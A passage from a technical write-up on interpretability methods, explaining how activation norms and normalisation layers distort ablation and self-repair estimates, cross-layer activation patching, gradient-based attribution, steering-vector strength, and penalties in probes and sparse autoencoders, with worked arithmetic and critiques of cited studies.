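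For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the ratio S/S′ was measured on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. It was above 1 on 90.66 per cent of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. This is the order expected from the geometry, but the choice of tokens probably raised all three figures. When a head strongly supports the correct answer, other components tend to support it too, so their outputs are likely to point in the same direction, and removing one of them reduces the norm of the residual stream more. In one head of GPT-2 small, however, the three kinds of ablation changed the scale factor by similar amounts.

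The overall estimate of normalisation's contribution is less certain. Rushing and Nanda subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP blocks from the total self-repair and attributed the remainder to the final scale factor. On each head's top 2 per cent of tokens, this remainder averaged around 30 per cent of the direct effect in many layers. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 30 per cent as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restored 70 per cent of the direct effect, for example, a remainder equal to 30 per cent of that effect would be about 43 per cent of the self-repair.

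They also replaced every negative share with 0 and every share above 100 per cent with 100. This can distort the average because the shares are so noisy. If rescaling restored 100 per cent on half the tokens and took away 100 per cent on the other half, the true average would be zero, but the clipped average would be 50 per cent. They present the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists and not as a precise measurement, which seems right.

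The rest of the repair comes from components that change their output. Rushing and Nanda found neurons in the last MLP block that normally lower the logit of the token that an earlier head promotes. Suppose the head adds 1 to that logit and the neurons subtract 0.7 in response. If removing the head also stops the neurons from subtracting anything, the logit falls by only 0.3.

### Repair that normalisation does not explain

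In GPT-2 small, rescaling cannot be the main reason the margin stays high after heads are removed. Three heads that copy the right name to the output contribute 2.52 of the model's 2.57 margin. If only the final scale factor changed after their removal, the margin would be 0.05 × S/S′, which is close to zero for any plausible ratio, but the measured margin was 2.29. Gong and colleagues found that the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those heads at their original outputs after the removal lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

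Rescaling could still have enlarged the signals that the backup heads receive inside the model. To test this, Gong and colleagues recorded the scale factor of every normalisation layer in the intact model and used the recorded values in the ablated runs. They first checked that replaying the values without an ablation reproduced the original logits to within 0.001. They then ranked the heads by how much more removing each one mattered once the three main heads were gone. Freezing the scale factors raised the AUC for identifying the backup heads from 0.941 to 0.983. When they also froze the means that LayerNorm subtracts, the AUC was 0.978.

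Rescaling therefore did not create the backup signal. In the frozen runs, the backup heads kept about 81 per cent of their increase in importance, while the average change for the other heads fell from roughly zero to below zero. We would expect this if the shorter stream had been making every remaining write look somewhat more important. Changing the kind of ablation had a similar benefit. Without freezing, the AUC was 0.974 with mean ablation and 0.961 with resample ablation, compared with 0.941 with zero ablation. These figures all come from one task in a small model with only eight backup heads.

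Ahmad and colleagues swapped activations rather than deleting them. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and in each model they found one or two MLP neurons that accounted for more than half of the verdict. They replaced these neurons' activations with those from a matching statement of the opposite truth value, then amplified the change up to fourfold. The table shows the effect on the norm of the final residual stream for true statements in the three models where they measured it.

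| Model | Ordinary swap | Fourfold swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2% shorter | 14% shorter |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.3% longer | 8% longer |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.4% longer | 12% longer |

The same expansion of the square as before explains this. A swap adds a vector v that points slightly against the stream h, so the term 2 h·v is negative and grows in proportion to the length of v, while ‖v‖² grows with its square. If the stream has norm 100 and the cosine between h and v is −0.05, the norm falls until v reaches length 5, returns to 100 at length 10, and rises to 105.8 at length 40. Ordinary swaps can also change the norm, however, and on false statements Gemma's stream was 7 per cent shorter after one.

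In these experiments, some later neurons went from opposing the verdict to supporting it. Rescaling can't do this, because multiplying a contribution by a positive number never changes its sign. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the change in the neurons they checked, and in half the cases it would have changed the contribution in the opposite direction.

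This is compatible with the earlier estimate of 30 per cent. In Rushing and Nanda's formula, the ratio multiplies a whole logit, which may be 15, whereas here it multiplies the contribution of one neuron, which was below 3 in the intact models. Ahmad and colleagues also say that their result does not apply to deletions, for which they still recommend a control with frozen scale factors.

Their larger claim is that ablation reveals an opposition to the signal that already existed in the intact model, so self-repair is not a reaction to damage. Within the range of natural activations, the contribution of most later components changed linearly as the swap grew. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components they tested, and most of these opposed the signal in the intact model. The evidence comes mainly from true-or-false questions with the answer read from a single token,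 so the claim may not apply to every kind of self-repair.

### When to freeze normalisation

Freezing is appropriate for measuring what a component's write contributed. For a head with no later blocks, freezing the final scale factor makes the change in a logit exactly equal to the change in direct effect. In the example, this gives −0.5 instead of −0.21. For earlier components, freezing only the final normalisation layer lets later blocks respond as usual but prevents changes in its scale factor from affecting the logits. Freezing every normalisation layer, as Gong and colleagues did, also stops the ablation from enlarging the rest of each block's input.

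A frozen run doesn't show what the model would do without the component, because the real model would recalculate its scale factors. It misses any effect the component has through the norm. For example, the entropy neurons that regulate a model's confidence would appear to have almost no effect if the final scale factor were frozen. Zeroing the massive activations of Llama 2 7B normally makes the token's other coordinates far larger in the next block's input. With frozen scale factors, the normalisation layer would still divide by about 48, and the other coordinates would stay tiny.

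Freezing also removes the guarantee that each block receives a vector of standard length. This hardly matters if the norm changes by 2 per cent, but it rules out freezing for most patches that replace the whole stream. If a patched vector is five times as long as the original, a frozen normalisation layer gives the block an input five times the normal length, which it never received in training.

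It is usually worth doing both runs, since the difference between them is the part of the effect that depends on recalculating the scale factors. If only one run is practical, mean or resample ablation is a better default than zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda also suggest path patching, which replaces a write only in the input of a chosen later component. The scale factor in that component's normalisation layer can still change.

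### Patches from one layer into another

Patchscopes and similar methods take a residual stream vector from one prompt and insert it into another, often at a different layer, to get the model to describe what the vector contains. Suppose the vector comes from layer 20, where the typical norm is 300, and goes into layer 6, where the typical norm is 60. A pre-norm model normalizes the next block's input, so the vector's larger norm doesn't affect what the block computes. But the block's output still has a length suited to layer 6, so it changes the direction of the stream less than usual. An output of norm 6 at right angles to the stream turns a stream of norm 60 by 5.7 degrees and one of norm 300 by only 1.1 degrees, about a fifth as much.

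The effect adds up over the following layers. The norm of the stream normally rises from 60 at layer 6 to 300 at layer 20. If the writes between these layers sum to a vector at right angles to the stream at layer 6, that sum has norm 294, and the vector from layer 6 has a cosine of 0.2 with the stream at layer 20. If a vector of norm 300 is inserted at layer 6, and the writes keep their usual length and their sum is still at right angles to the stream there, the inserted vector has a cosine of 0.71 with the stream at layer 20. The inserted content would appear to persist, but only because the inserted vector was too long.

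Patching an activation from an early layer into a later one has the opposite problem. A vector of norm 60 placed at layer 20 is so short that the next few updates to the residual stream can overwhelm it. In a model such as OLMo 2, whose blocks take the residual stream as input without normalising it, the wrong norm would also affect the next block directly.

The remedy is to multiply the vector by the ratio of the typical norms:

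h_inserted = h · (typical norm at the target layer) / (typical norm at the source layer)

Here the ratio is 60/300, or 0.2. One could instead give the inserted vector the same norm as the vector it replaces, but that would discard information the ratio preserves about whether the token's stream had an unusually large or small norm at the source layer. The typical norms should again be medians over ordinary tokens.

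Rescaling corrects the length of the vector but not its encoding. The average residual stream at layer 20 may point in a different direction from the average at layer 6, and the model may represent the same concept along different directions at the two layers. A vector moved from layer 20 to layer 6 also already contains the results of layers 7 to 20, and those layers then process it again. Subtracting the source layer's average and adding the target layer's corrects the difference between the averages. A learned linear map, like the one in the tuned lens, can correct more, but it can also add information that the original vector didn't contain.

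Encodings seem to carry over between nearby layers. In GPT-2 small, Rushing and Nanda fed the residual stream that the main name-copying heads receive to the backup heads, which are mostly in later layers, and the backup heads began copying the name. The patch did not need rescaling here because the heads' own normalisation layer brings the vector to standard length. For patches between more distant layers, a useful control is to insert a vector from the same source layer but an unrelated prompt, rescaled in the same way. If the output changes just as much, the content of the original vector was not the cause.

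### Comparing effects across layers

The usual way to compare patches at different layers is to express each effect as a share of the gap between the clean and the corrupted run. With m for the margin of the right answer,

share restored = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

If the margin is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, a patch that brings it to 0 restores 50 per cent, regardless of the layer patched. This percentage needs no correction for the norm, because the patch uses a real activation from the same layer and the effect is measured in units of output. Patching the whole residual stream at every position restores 100 per cent at any depth, so comparing layers is informative only if the patch covers one position or one component.

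The share is unstable when the gap is small. With a gap of 0.1, a random fluctuation of 0.05 looks like half the effect. Adding up the restored margins over all prompts and dividing by the sum of the gaps is safer than averaging the individual shares. The direction of the patch also matters. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, restoring one in the corrupted run fully recovers the answer, while corrupting one in the clean run has no effect.

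The norm does matter in experiments that corrupt an activation with random noise instead of using a second prompt. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 4,096 coordinates has a norm of about 6.4. That is 11 per cent of the stream's norm at layer 6, which is 60, but only 2 per cent of its norm at layer 20, which is 300, so layer 20 would seem more robust. Adding noise equal to 10 per cent of the stream's norm requires a standard deviation of 0.094 at layer 6 and 0.47 at layer 20.

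Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, measured each layer's effect relative to the variation in the model's output. They replaced a block's write at the last position with the write from a similar prompt, squared the change in the margin, averaged over prompts and divided by twice the variance of the margin. A value of 1 means the patched margin differs from the original as much as the margin for a randomly chosen prompt does. They treat values above 1 as a warning that the patch has pushed the model outside its normal range. They used the same measure for zero ablation, so the two interventions are directly comparable.

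Activation patching ranked the first MLP block highest among GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP blocks in a test of factual recall, while zero ablation ranked it ninth and direct logit attribution eleventh. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", replacing this block's output with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from first to ninety-fifth among the predicted next tokens. Across all the prompts, replacing the output did 2.3 times as much harm as deleting it.

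The result also shows that the size of an early write's direct contribution can be a poor guide to its total effect. When Guo and colleagues held the late attention and MLP blocks at their original outputs, 82 per cent of the swap's effect disappeared, so most of it had passed through those blocks rather than straight to the output.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Patching every component separately requires a separate run for each one. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a faster substitute, uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once:

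estimated effect = (replacement activation − original activation) · gradient of the output measure

This is accurate if the output changes in proportion to the activation. The output of a normalisation layer does so for small changes but not for large ones. When a patch adds a vector v at right angles to a stream h, it turns the stream by an angle θ. After normalisation, the true component along v is √d · sin θ, but the gradient estimate is √d · tan θ. The table gives both in units of √d.

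| Length of v relative to the stream | Component along v, predicted | Component along v, actual | Component along the old stream, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

The gradient also predicts that the component along the old stream stays at 1, so it doesn't account for the shrinking of what was already there. The error is below 1 per cent for a typical write a tenth as long as the stream, but it can be large for a patch that replaces most of the stream. The estimate is useless for a vector taken from a much later layer without rescaling.

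Gradient estimates of ablations have a related error. They account for the change in the scale factor but ignore the term ‖u‖². In the example of a write of norm 20 in a stream of norm 105.8, the gradient estimate is that zero ablation will enlarge the remaining logits by 7.1 per cent, but the true figure is 5.8 per cent.

Normalisation seems to matter little when patches are small. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small did not make attribution patching more accurate. This fits the table, since most attention heads write vectors much shorter than the residual stream.

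*AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified and corrected for two other reasons why attribution patching overlooks important components. First, attention weights can be so close to 0 or 1 that their gradient almost vanishes, even though a large patch would change them. Second, gradients through different later blocks can cancel, so AtP* repeats the calculation several times, each time leaving out the gradient through one layer's blocks. Neither correction makes a normalisation layer any more linear, so AtP* is still unreliable for large patches of the stream.

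Self-repair is another limit, because a gradient from the intact model contains little information about components that become important only after others fail. In Gong and colleagues' test, attribution patching identified the backup heads with an AUC of 0.650, and AtP* did so with 0.665. Calculating AtP* before and after removing the main heads and taking the difference raised the AUC to 0.938.

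Kramár and colleagues recommend using the fast estimate to select candidates and then patching those properly. They also give a way to bound the probability that the selection has missed an important component. For large patches, one can move from the original activation to the replacement in several small steps and average the gradients across them. This follows the curve of the normalisation layer much more closely but requires a forward and a backward pass for each step.

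## Setting the strength of a steering vector at different layers

An activation patch takes its vector from a real run, so the vector's length comes with it. With a steering vector, which researchers add to the stream to change the model's behaviour, someone has to choose the length. If v̂ is the vector's direction scaled to length 1, the steered stream is

h′ = h + a v̂

A pre-norm block receives only the direction of the stream, so the immediate effect of a depends on its size relative to the norm of h. If v̂ is at right angles to the stream, the stream turns by an angle whose tangent is a/‖h‖. In the earlier example, the typical norm is 60 at layer 6 and 300 at layer 20, so a vector of length 30 turns the stream by 26.6 degrees at layer 6 but only 5.7 degrees at layer 20. A vector of length 300 turns the stream by 45 degrees at layer 20 and by 79 degrees at layer 6, where it also shrinks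 the original content to a fifth of its usual size in the next block's input.

The gap between models can be much wider. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured mean residual stream norms of 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, each at the layer they steered (*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*). A vector of length 10 is 29 per cent of the mean norm in Llama and 0.6 per cent in Qwen. They therefore tried lengths up to 1,000 in Qwen, 400 in Gemma and 10 in Llama.

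### Best layers that are only convenient norms

Researchers often look for the best layer to steer by adding a vector of fixed length at each layer in turn. Suppose, though, that steering a model works equally well at every layer, and that the effect depends only on a/‖h‖, the length of the added vector divided by the norm of the activation. In this hypothetical model, the effect peaks when the ratio is 20 per cent, and stronger steering makes the text incoherent.

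| Layer | Typical norm | Share of the norm when a = 30 | Share when a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 50% | 100% |
| 14 | 150 | 20% | 40% |
| 20 | 300 | 10% | 20% |

Layer 14 appears best in a sweep with coefficient a = 30, and layer 20 appears best with a = 60, although no layer is better than another. This happens because the activation norm here grows by about 12 per cent a layer, so each doubling of the coefficient moves the apparent best layer about six layers deeper. Repeating the sweep with a different coefficient is therefore an easy test. If the apparent best layer moves deeper as the coefficient rises, the norm explains at least part of the result.

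### Strength as a share of the norm

The obvious remedy is to set the length as a share c of the stream's norm, which can be the norm of each token or the average norm r at the layer:

per token: h′ = h + c ‖h‖ v̂

per layer: h′ = h + c r v̂

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses the per-token version. The paper compares its method with six others on the same grid of strengths. Scaling the vectors to length 1 first keeps a method from scoring best merely because its raw vectors are long. The per-token version also turns the stream at every token by the same angle, if the vector is perpendicular to each stream.

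Setting the steering vector's length to a fraction c of each token's activation norm can go wrong at tokens with massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, c = 0.1 can add a vector of length 304 to the first token and one of length 2 to ordinary tokens. A late block cancels the massive values but not the added vector, which could then be far longer than everything else in that token's residual stream. Leaving the first position unsteered avoids this.

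Wu and colleagues use the per-layer version to make different models comparable. This version gives every token the same vector. If r is 300 and c is 0.1, the vector has length 30, which is 12.5 per cent of a residual stream of norm 240 and 8.3 per cent of one of norm 360. This difference is harmless for most purposes, but a poor choice of average can cause problems.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's numbers for Qwen show why. A vector of length 1,000 at right angles to a stream of norm 1,577 should lengthen the stream by a factor of

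√(1 + (1000/1577)²) = 1.18

but the measured factor was 1.57. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute the gap to the tokens the model generates, whose norms average only about 840. The arithmetic nearly fits, since a norm of 840 gives 1.55. However, by their own description they measured the factor on prompt tokens, so the norms of generated tokens can't explain it.

A few prompt tokens with very large norms would explain it better. Suppose one token in twenty has norm 16,300 and the others have norm 800. The mean norm is then 1,575, close to the reported one. Steering increases the norm of the ordinary tokens by a factor of 1.60 and barely changes that of the large one, for an average factor of 1.57. The average cosine between the steered and original streams is 0.64, which also matches the measurement. The Llama results have the same gap. With a mean norm of 35, adding a vector of length 17.9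 should increase the norm by a factor of 1.12, but random directions of that length gave 1.74, which is what we would expect if ordinary tokens had a norm of about 13.

A coefficient of 1,000 in Qwen was nominally 63 per cent of the norm, but it was probably about 125 per cent of an ordinary prompt token's norm and 119 per cent of a generated token's. The median norm over the positions to be steered is a much safer unit for the coefficient than the mean norm over a prompt.

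### Strength in units of the natural contrast

Most steering vectors are mean differences, v = μ₊ − μ₋. One can leave v at its original length and multiply it by a coefficient:

h′ = h + α v

An α of 1 then moves the stream by the average difference between the two sets of examples. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) uses this unit with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text as input. The vector is the difference between the model's average streams on frightening and neutral pictures. The experiment tested whether adding the vector makes the model more likely to declare earthquake-damaged buildings unsafe.

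Zhou also argues against scaling by the full norm. At layers 22 to 24, the mean stream norms were 244 to 391, and the vectors were 33 to 59 long. A coefficient of 1 in units of the norm would have added a vector about seven times as long as any contrast in the data, enough to push the stream far outside its normal range and ruin the text.

The results of Wu and colleagues suggest that this worry is justified. They first steered five Qwen3 models at two thirds of their depth, using a vector with the same norm as the residual stream. The share of concepts that passed their tests for a specific effect ranged from 25 to 88 per cent across the models. When they used a larger set of concepts and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, the range was 71 to 100 per cent. This difference may not be due to strength alone, because the layer also changed, but they also found that the effect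 peaks at low to intermediate shares of the norm and then declines.

This is an argument against c = 1 rather than against the unit. The two coefficients are related by

c = α ‖v‖ / r

and the strength that Zhou settled on, α = 0.5, is about 7 per cent of the norm. Setting c to 0.07 would have added almost the same vector. Within one layer, the choice of unit is only bookkeeping. It matters when the same number is carried to another layer, as in the earlier example, where the mean difference has length 6 at layer 6 and 15 at layer 20.

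| Setting kept fixed | Length added at layer 6 | Length added at layer 20 | Shares of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw length of 15 | 15 | 15 | 25% and 5% |
| One natural contrast | 6 | 15 | 10% and 5% |
| 10 per cent of the norm | 6 | 30 | 10% and 10% |

The contrast unit keeps steering close to the size of differences that occur in real activations, but a vector of that size can still reduce accuracy. In Zhou's check on emotion recognition with four classes, α = 1 cut the average accuracy over the classes from 0.611 to 0.339, where chance is 0.25. One likely reason is that the vector came from only the last prompt token but was applied at every position in the prompt and the answer. Another is that each of the three layers had its own vector, and their lengths accumulate if all three were added in one run and point in roughly the same direction.

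The unit also depends on the examples. More vivid pictures would probably give a longer vector, and then α = 1 would mean a stronger push. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, removes some of this arbitrariness by scaling the vectors for seven behaviours to their average length m at each layer. Because coefficients in this unit are still not comparable between layers, Raj also reports the relative strength

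η = |α| m / r

However, the search for the best layer starts with α = ±1 at every layer, so it tests layers at different relative strengths. It then tries coefficients up to ±2 in a window of nine layers around the best-scoring layer. This can find a better strength for layers in the window, but a layer outside it that needed α = 2 is never tested at that strength.

### Rotations that keep the norm

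Adding a vector usually lengthens the stream, which makes later writes turn it less. A rotation avoids this. Vu and Nguyen's Angular Steering, from 2025, changes the stream only within a plane spanned by two perpendicular unit vectors, b₁ and b₂, the first of which is the steering direction. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, use the rotation

h′ = h − p + R p

where p is the part of h that lies in the plane and R turns it by an angle θ. They chose it because added vectors are sensitive to differences in norm between layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found that the norm grows rapidly in the early layers, levels off in the middle and rises steeply near the output, so a fixed length is a roughly constant share of the norm only in the middle.

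Dang and Ngo also claim that the formula normally used for Angular Steering fails to keep the norm. As they print it, the formula is

h′ = h − p + ‖p‖ (cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

and the claim appears to be wrong. The new part has the same length as p and, like p, is at right angles to the rest of the stream, so the total length can't change. The real difference is that this formula sends every token to the same angle in the plane, while a rotation turns each token from wherever it was. Even at θ = 0, the formula moves most tokens. The more stable text that Dang and Ngo report may therefore come from this difference or from their choice of layers. They steer only where the averages of the two sets of examples fall on opposite sides of zero along the steering direction.

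Rotating the residual stream by the same angle within a plane can change it by different amounts at different layers. A rotation by θ moves the stream a distance of 2‖p‖ sin(θ/2), where p is the stream's component in the plane. If p is 5 per cent as long as the stream, a half turn in the plane moves the stream by 10 per cent of its norm and changes its direction by 5.7 degrees. If p is 20 per cent as long, the same half turn moves it by 40 per cent and changes its direction by 23 degrees. Comparing strength between layers therefore requires the size of p at each layer.

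Rescaling the residual stream to its original norm after adding a steering vector matters little when the vector is small. A perpendicular vector 10 per cent as long as the stream lengthens it by only 0.5 per cent, while one as long as the stream lengthens it by 41 per cent. In a pre-norm model, rescaling doesn't change what the next block computes, because the block normalizes its input. It does shrink the original content relative to what later blocks add, so whether it helps has to be tested.

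### Strength matched by effect on the output

The remaining unit ignores length and adjusts each vector until it has a chosen effect. Luo and colleagues' method of matching vectors by KL divergence, described earlier, fixes the disturbance on neutral prompts. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, fix the change in behaviour instead. They steered with directions from sparse autoencoders and recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the share of refused requests by 10 percentage points:

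α* = min {α : B(α) − B(0) ≥ 0.10}

where B is the refusal rate. They use it to ask why some directions are harder to steer with than others, so α* is the result of the experiment rather than a setting.

Matching steering vectors by effect makes them comparable at any depth, but it can't show which layer has the larger effect, because the strengths were chosen to make the effects equal. The comparison has to use a quantity that wasn't matched. One can compare the damage to other abilities when the change in behaviour is matched, or the change in behaviour when the disturbance is matched.

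### Whether equal relative strength has equal effects

Relative strength removes one source of difference between layers, but it does not make steering effects equal. Even at a single layer, directions of the same length differ a great deal in their effects. Khan and colleagues found that, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the features that reached the threshold needed coefficients from 2 to 10. Features with close neighbours among the autoencoder's directions tended to need smaller coefficients, probably because pushing along one direction also pushes along similar ones.

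Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested this more directly by matching both the growth in norm and the cosine with the original stream. In Qwen, they compared one feature direction, a sum of three feature directions and 50 random directions, all of which multiplied the norm by 1.50 to 1.58 with a cosine of 0.64. The sum of three produced meaningless codes in place of content in 7 of 72 answers, the single feature in 1 of 90 and the random directions in 6 of 2,400. In Llama, at norm factors of 1.6 to 1.7, the feature directions made 12.5 to 20.8 per cent of answers to unrelated tasks degenerate, while random directions made none.

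The contrast unit works no better. In Zhou's experiment, half a contrast was a usable strength for fear, but even the weakest positive setting of the sadness vector made the model answer "sadness" for at least 98.6 per cent of the pictures. Half a contrast also raised the share of "fear" answers by 7.5 percentage points on one set of 280 pictures and by 45.7 on another. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, so either the effect depends heavily on the pictures or one of the figures is wrong.

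Wu and colleagues found that a steering vector's effect differed sharply between layers even when they set its strength as a share of the activation norm. The effect rose with depth and peaked in late layers, and their search picked a layer about 80 per cent of the way through every Qwen3 model.

### A collapse in the late layers

One result seems to show instead that late layers are fragile. Khan and colleagues found that steering at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B made so much of the output incoherent that they excluded the layer from their main analysis. They attribute this to the norm of the residual stream, which they give as about 188, compared with 75 at layer 22, and say that the same coefficient therefore applied about 2.5 times as much force.

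Whether that follows depends on what the coefficient multiplies. The table shows what a coefficient of 3 would add under three interpretations, assuming the autoencoder's directions have length 1.

| Reading of the coefficient | Length added at layer 22 | Length added at layer 24 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It multiplies the direction alone | 3 | 3 | The push is relatively weaker at layer 24 (1.6% against 4%) |
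| It also multiplies the stream's norm | 225 | 564 | The push is three times the norm at both layers |
| It also multiplies some other quantity, equal to 75 and 188 | 225 | 564 | The push is relatively stronger at layer 24 if the norm grew less than 2.5-fold |

The first reading follows the formula in the paper, but it can't explain a collapse at layer 24. The second gives both layers the same relative strength, and a vector three times as long as the stream should have ruined the text at layer 22 as well. The third fits best. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report a mean norm of 772 at layer 20 of the same model. That is ten times the supposed norm at layer 22, a large gap even if a few tokens with large norms inflate the mean. They also found that a vector of length 200, close to 225, changed the model's voice cleanly, while one of length 400 cut the variety of words to about half of normal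 or less.

The hidden multiplier could be, for example, the largest value that features reach at each layer. If so, layer 24 collapsed because it was steered more strongly relative to its activation norm. The result would then show the risk of using fixed coefficients, but it wouldn't be evidence that late layers tolerate less steering at equal relative strength.

The larger Gemma-2-9B had the opposite problem. At layer 36, 46 per cent of the features never reached the threshold, compared with 3 per cent at layer 20. Khan and colleagues conclude that steering is harder in late layers, but the unit of their coefficients is unclear, so the coefficients may have been too small there.

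### Why layers differ at equal strength

A vector added early passes through more blocks, each of which can amplify, counteract or transform it. It also shrinks relative to the residual stream as the stream grows. In the example, 10 per cent of the norm is a vector of length 6 at layer 6 and one of length 30 at layer 20. If no later block responded to them, they would make up 0.9 and 4.7 per cent of a final stream of norm 640. At equal relative strength, the later vector has five times the direct effect on the logits, but the earlier one can act indirectly through fourteen more layers.

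The best layer to steer depends on how the experiment measures success. Wu and colleagues compared the log-probability of words for the concept itself, such as "Paris", with that of words for a similar concept, such as "Tokyo". This measure favours late layers, because a vector that points towards the right output words can improve the score directly. Changing how the model plans a whole answer may depend on more of the later blocks processing the vector, and on later tokens attending more to the steered ones.

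The model may also represent the concept differently at different depths. Dang and Ngo projected activations for harmful and harmless requests onto one direction in Qwen2.5-7B. The two sets of projections were near zero and overlapped in the early layers, separated clearly in the middle layers, and separated less strongly near the output. Adding 10 per cent of the residual stream's norm along this direction at an early layer therefore pushes the stream in a direction that does not yet separate the two kinds of request.

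Studies differ in which token positions they steer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add the vector to every token of the prompt and the answer, while Raj adds it only from the start of the answer. With the first method, later attention blocks attend to many steered tokens, so the two sets of results are hard to compare even at the same layer and relative strength.

### Comparing layers over a range of strengths

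No single unit makes steering strengths equivalent across layers, so a fair comparison needs a curve of effect against strength for each layer. One can measure the median activation norm at the positions to be steered, try vectors with lengths such as 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent of that norm, and record the change in behaviour and the damage at each length. One can then compare the layers, each at its own best strength within the same limit on damage. Reporting the raw length and the contrast multiple next to each percentage lets readers convert between units.

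The usual detectors of damage from steering check for repeated words and very short answers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that such a detector reported no failures in settings where the model recycled whole phrases, which had reduced the variety of words to about a third of normal. A sweep that relies on such a detector will overestimate how strongly each layer can be steered without damaging the output.

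Raj limits damage by requiring that accuracy on three general tests fall by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, with a margin for sampling error. Of the nonzero settings chosen under the 1-point limit, only 37.5 per cent both preserved the behaviour change and stayed within the limit on new data, compared with 72.7 per cent for the 3-point limit and 76.8 per cent for the 5-point limit. A 1-point limit is close to the noise in such tests. If steering changes the result on 5 per cent of 1,500 questions, the change in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Raj also fixes the layer before measuring any damage, so a layer with a slightly smaller effect and far less damage can't be chosen.

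## Training probes and sparse autoencoders on several layers

In a steering experiment, researchers set the length of the vector explicitly. When they train a probe or a sparse autoencoder, the size of the activations influences the result less visibly, by changing the effect of the other training settings. The same penalty can be strong at layer 6 and weak at layer 20, so the resulting probes or autoencoders may differ even if the two layers contain the same information.

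### Weight penalties in probes

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a property of the text from activations. A linear probe computes w·h + b, and training often adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the average prediction error to limit overfitting. If every activation is multiplied by c, dividing w by c gives the same predictions but makes the penalty c² times smaller. In the earlier example, the typical norm is 60 at layer 6 and 300 at layer 20, so the same λ is 25 times weaker at layer 20.

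Ridge regression adds an L2 penalty to squared error. Along a principal direction with variance v, the probe keeps a fraction v/(v + λ) of the weight it would have without the penalty. With λ = 1, it keeps 50 per cent of its weight along a direction with a standard deviation of 1 at layer 6. If layer 20's activations were exactly five times those at layer 6, the same direction would have a standard deviation of 5, and the probe would keep 96 per cent. Along directions with a standard deviation of 10 or more at layer 6, it would keep at least 99 per cent at both layers.

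The probe at layer 6 therefore relies more on high-variance directions. If the property lies along other directions, accuracy will be lower at layer 6 because of scale alone. With few training texts, however, the stronger penalty may prevent overfitting and make layer 6 look better.

The remedy is to divide each layer's activations by its own constant and choose λ separately for each layer on held-out texts. Choosing λ separately is enough if the range of values tried is wide, but in this example the best values for two otherwise identical layers would differ by a factor of 25. Scale also affects probes without a weight penalty, because a fixed learning rate and a limited number of steps also limit how much the weights can change. If activations are c times larger, one step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by c times as much and the predictions by c² times as much.

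The syntax probes of Vigneaux and colleagues did almost equally well on raw and normalised streams from GPT-2. The best scores differed by about 47 of the 33,686 links between words in the development set. This result doesn't test how scale affects a weight penalty, because the training recipe lists no such penalty. Vigneaux and colleagues also trained only one probe at each point, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

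The larger gaps at the deepest points have at least two possible explanations. One is the division by each token's scale factor, which removes norm differences between tokens and which no probe matrix can reproduce. The other is that training might not find equally good matrices at both scales, since every probe started with the same learning rate, 0.001, and ran for at most 40 passes through the data. Dividing the raw streams at each depth by a single constant would show whether the gaps come from training or from the loss of norm differences.

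### The L1 penalty in sparse autoencoders

A basic sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into feature values f and then into a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty, which is a cost on the sum of the feature values:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The columns of W_dec, called decoder vectors, usually have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the feature values smaller and the decoder vectors longer.

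Now multiply every input by c. If both biases also become c times as large, the feature values and the reconstruction grow by the same factor, and the loss becomes

c²‖x − x̂‖² + cλ Σ fᵢ = c² (‖x − x̂‖² + (λ/c) Σ fᵢ)

The factor in front doesn't affect which autoencoder is best, so the only change is that λ becomes λ/c. The same λ is therefore five times weaker at norm 300 than at norm 60.

If a single feature's direction is present in the stream with strength a, minimising (a − f)² + λf gives an activation of f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every active feature, whatever the scale of the layer. The table shows the result for λ = 4.

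| Strength as a share of the norm | Layer 6: actual and learned value | Layer 20: actual and learned value |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.8 and 0 | 9 and 7 |
| 10% | 6 and 4 | 30 and 28 |
| 30% | 18 and 16 | 90 and 88 |

A researcher who trained both autoencoders with λ = 4 would find more active features and a smaller relative error at layer 20, and might conclude that layer 20 contains more concepts. If λ were raised to 20 for layer 20 only, that layer would lose the same proportions as layer 6 does with λ = 4.

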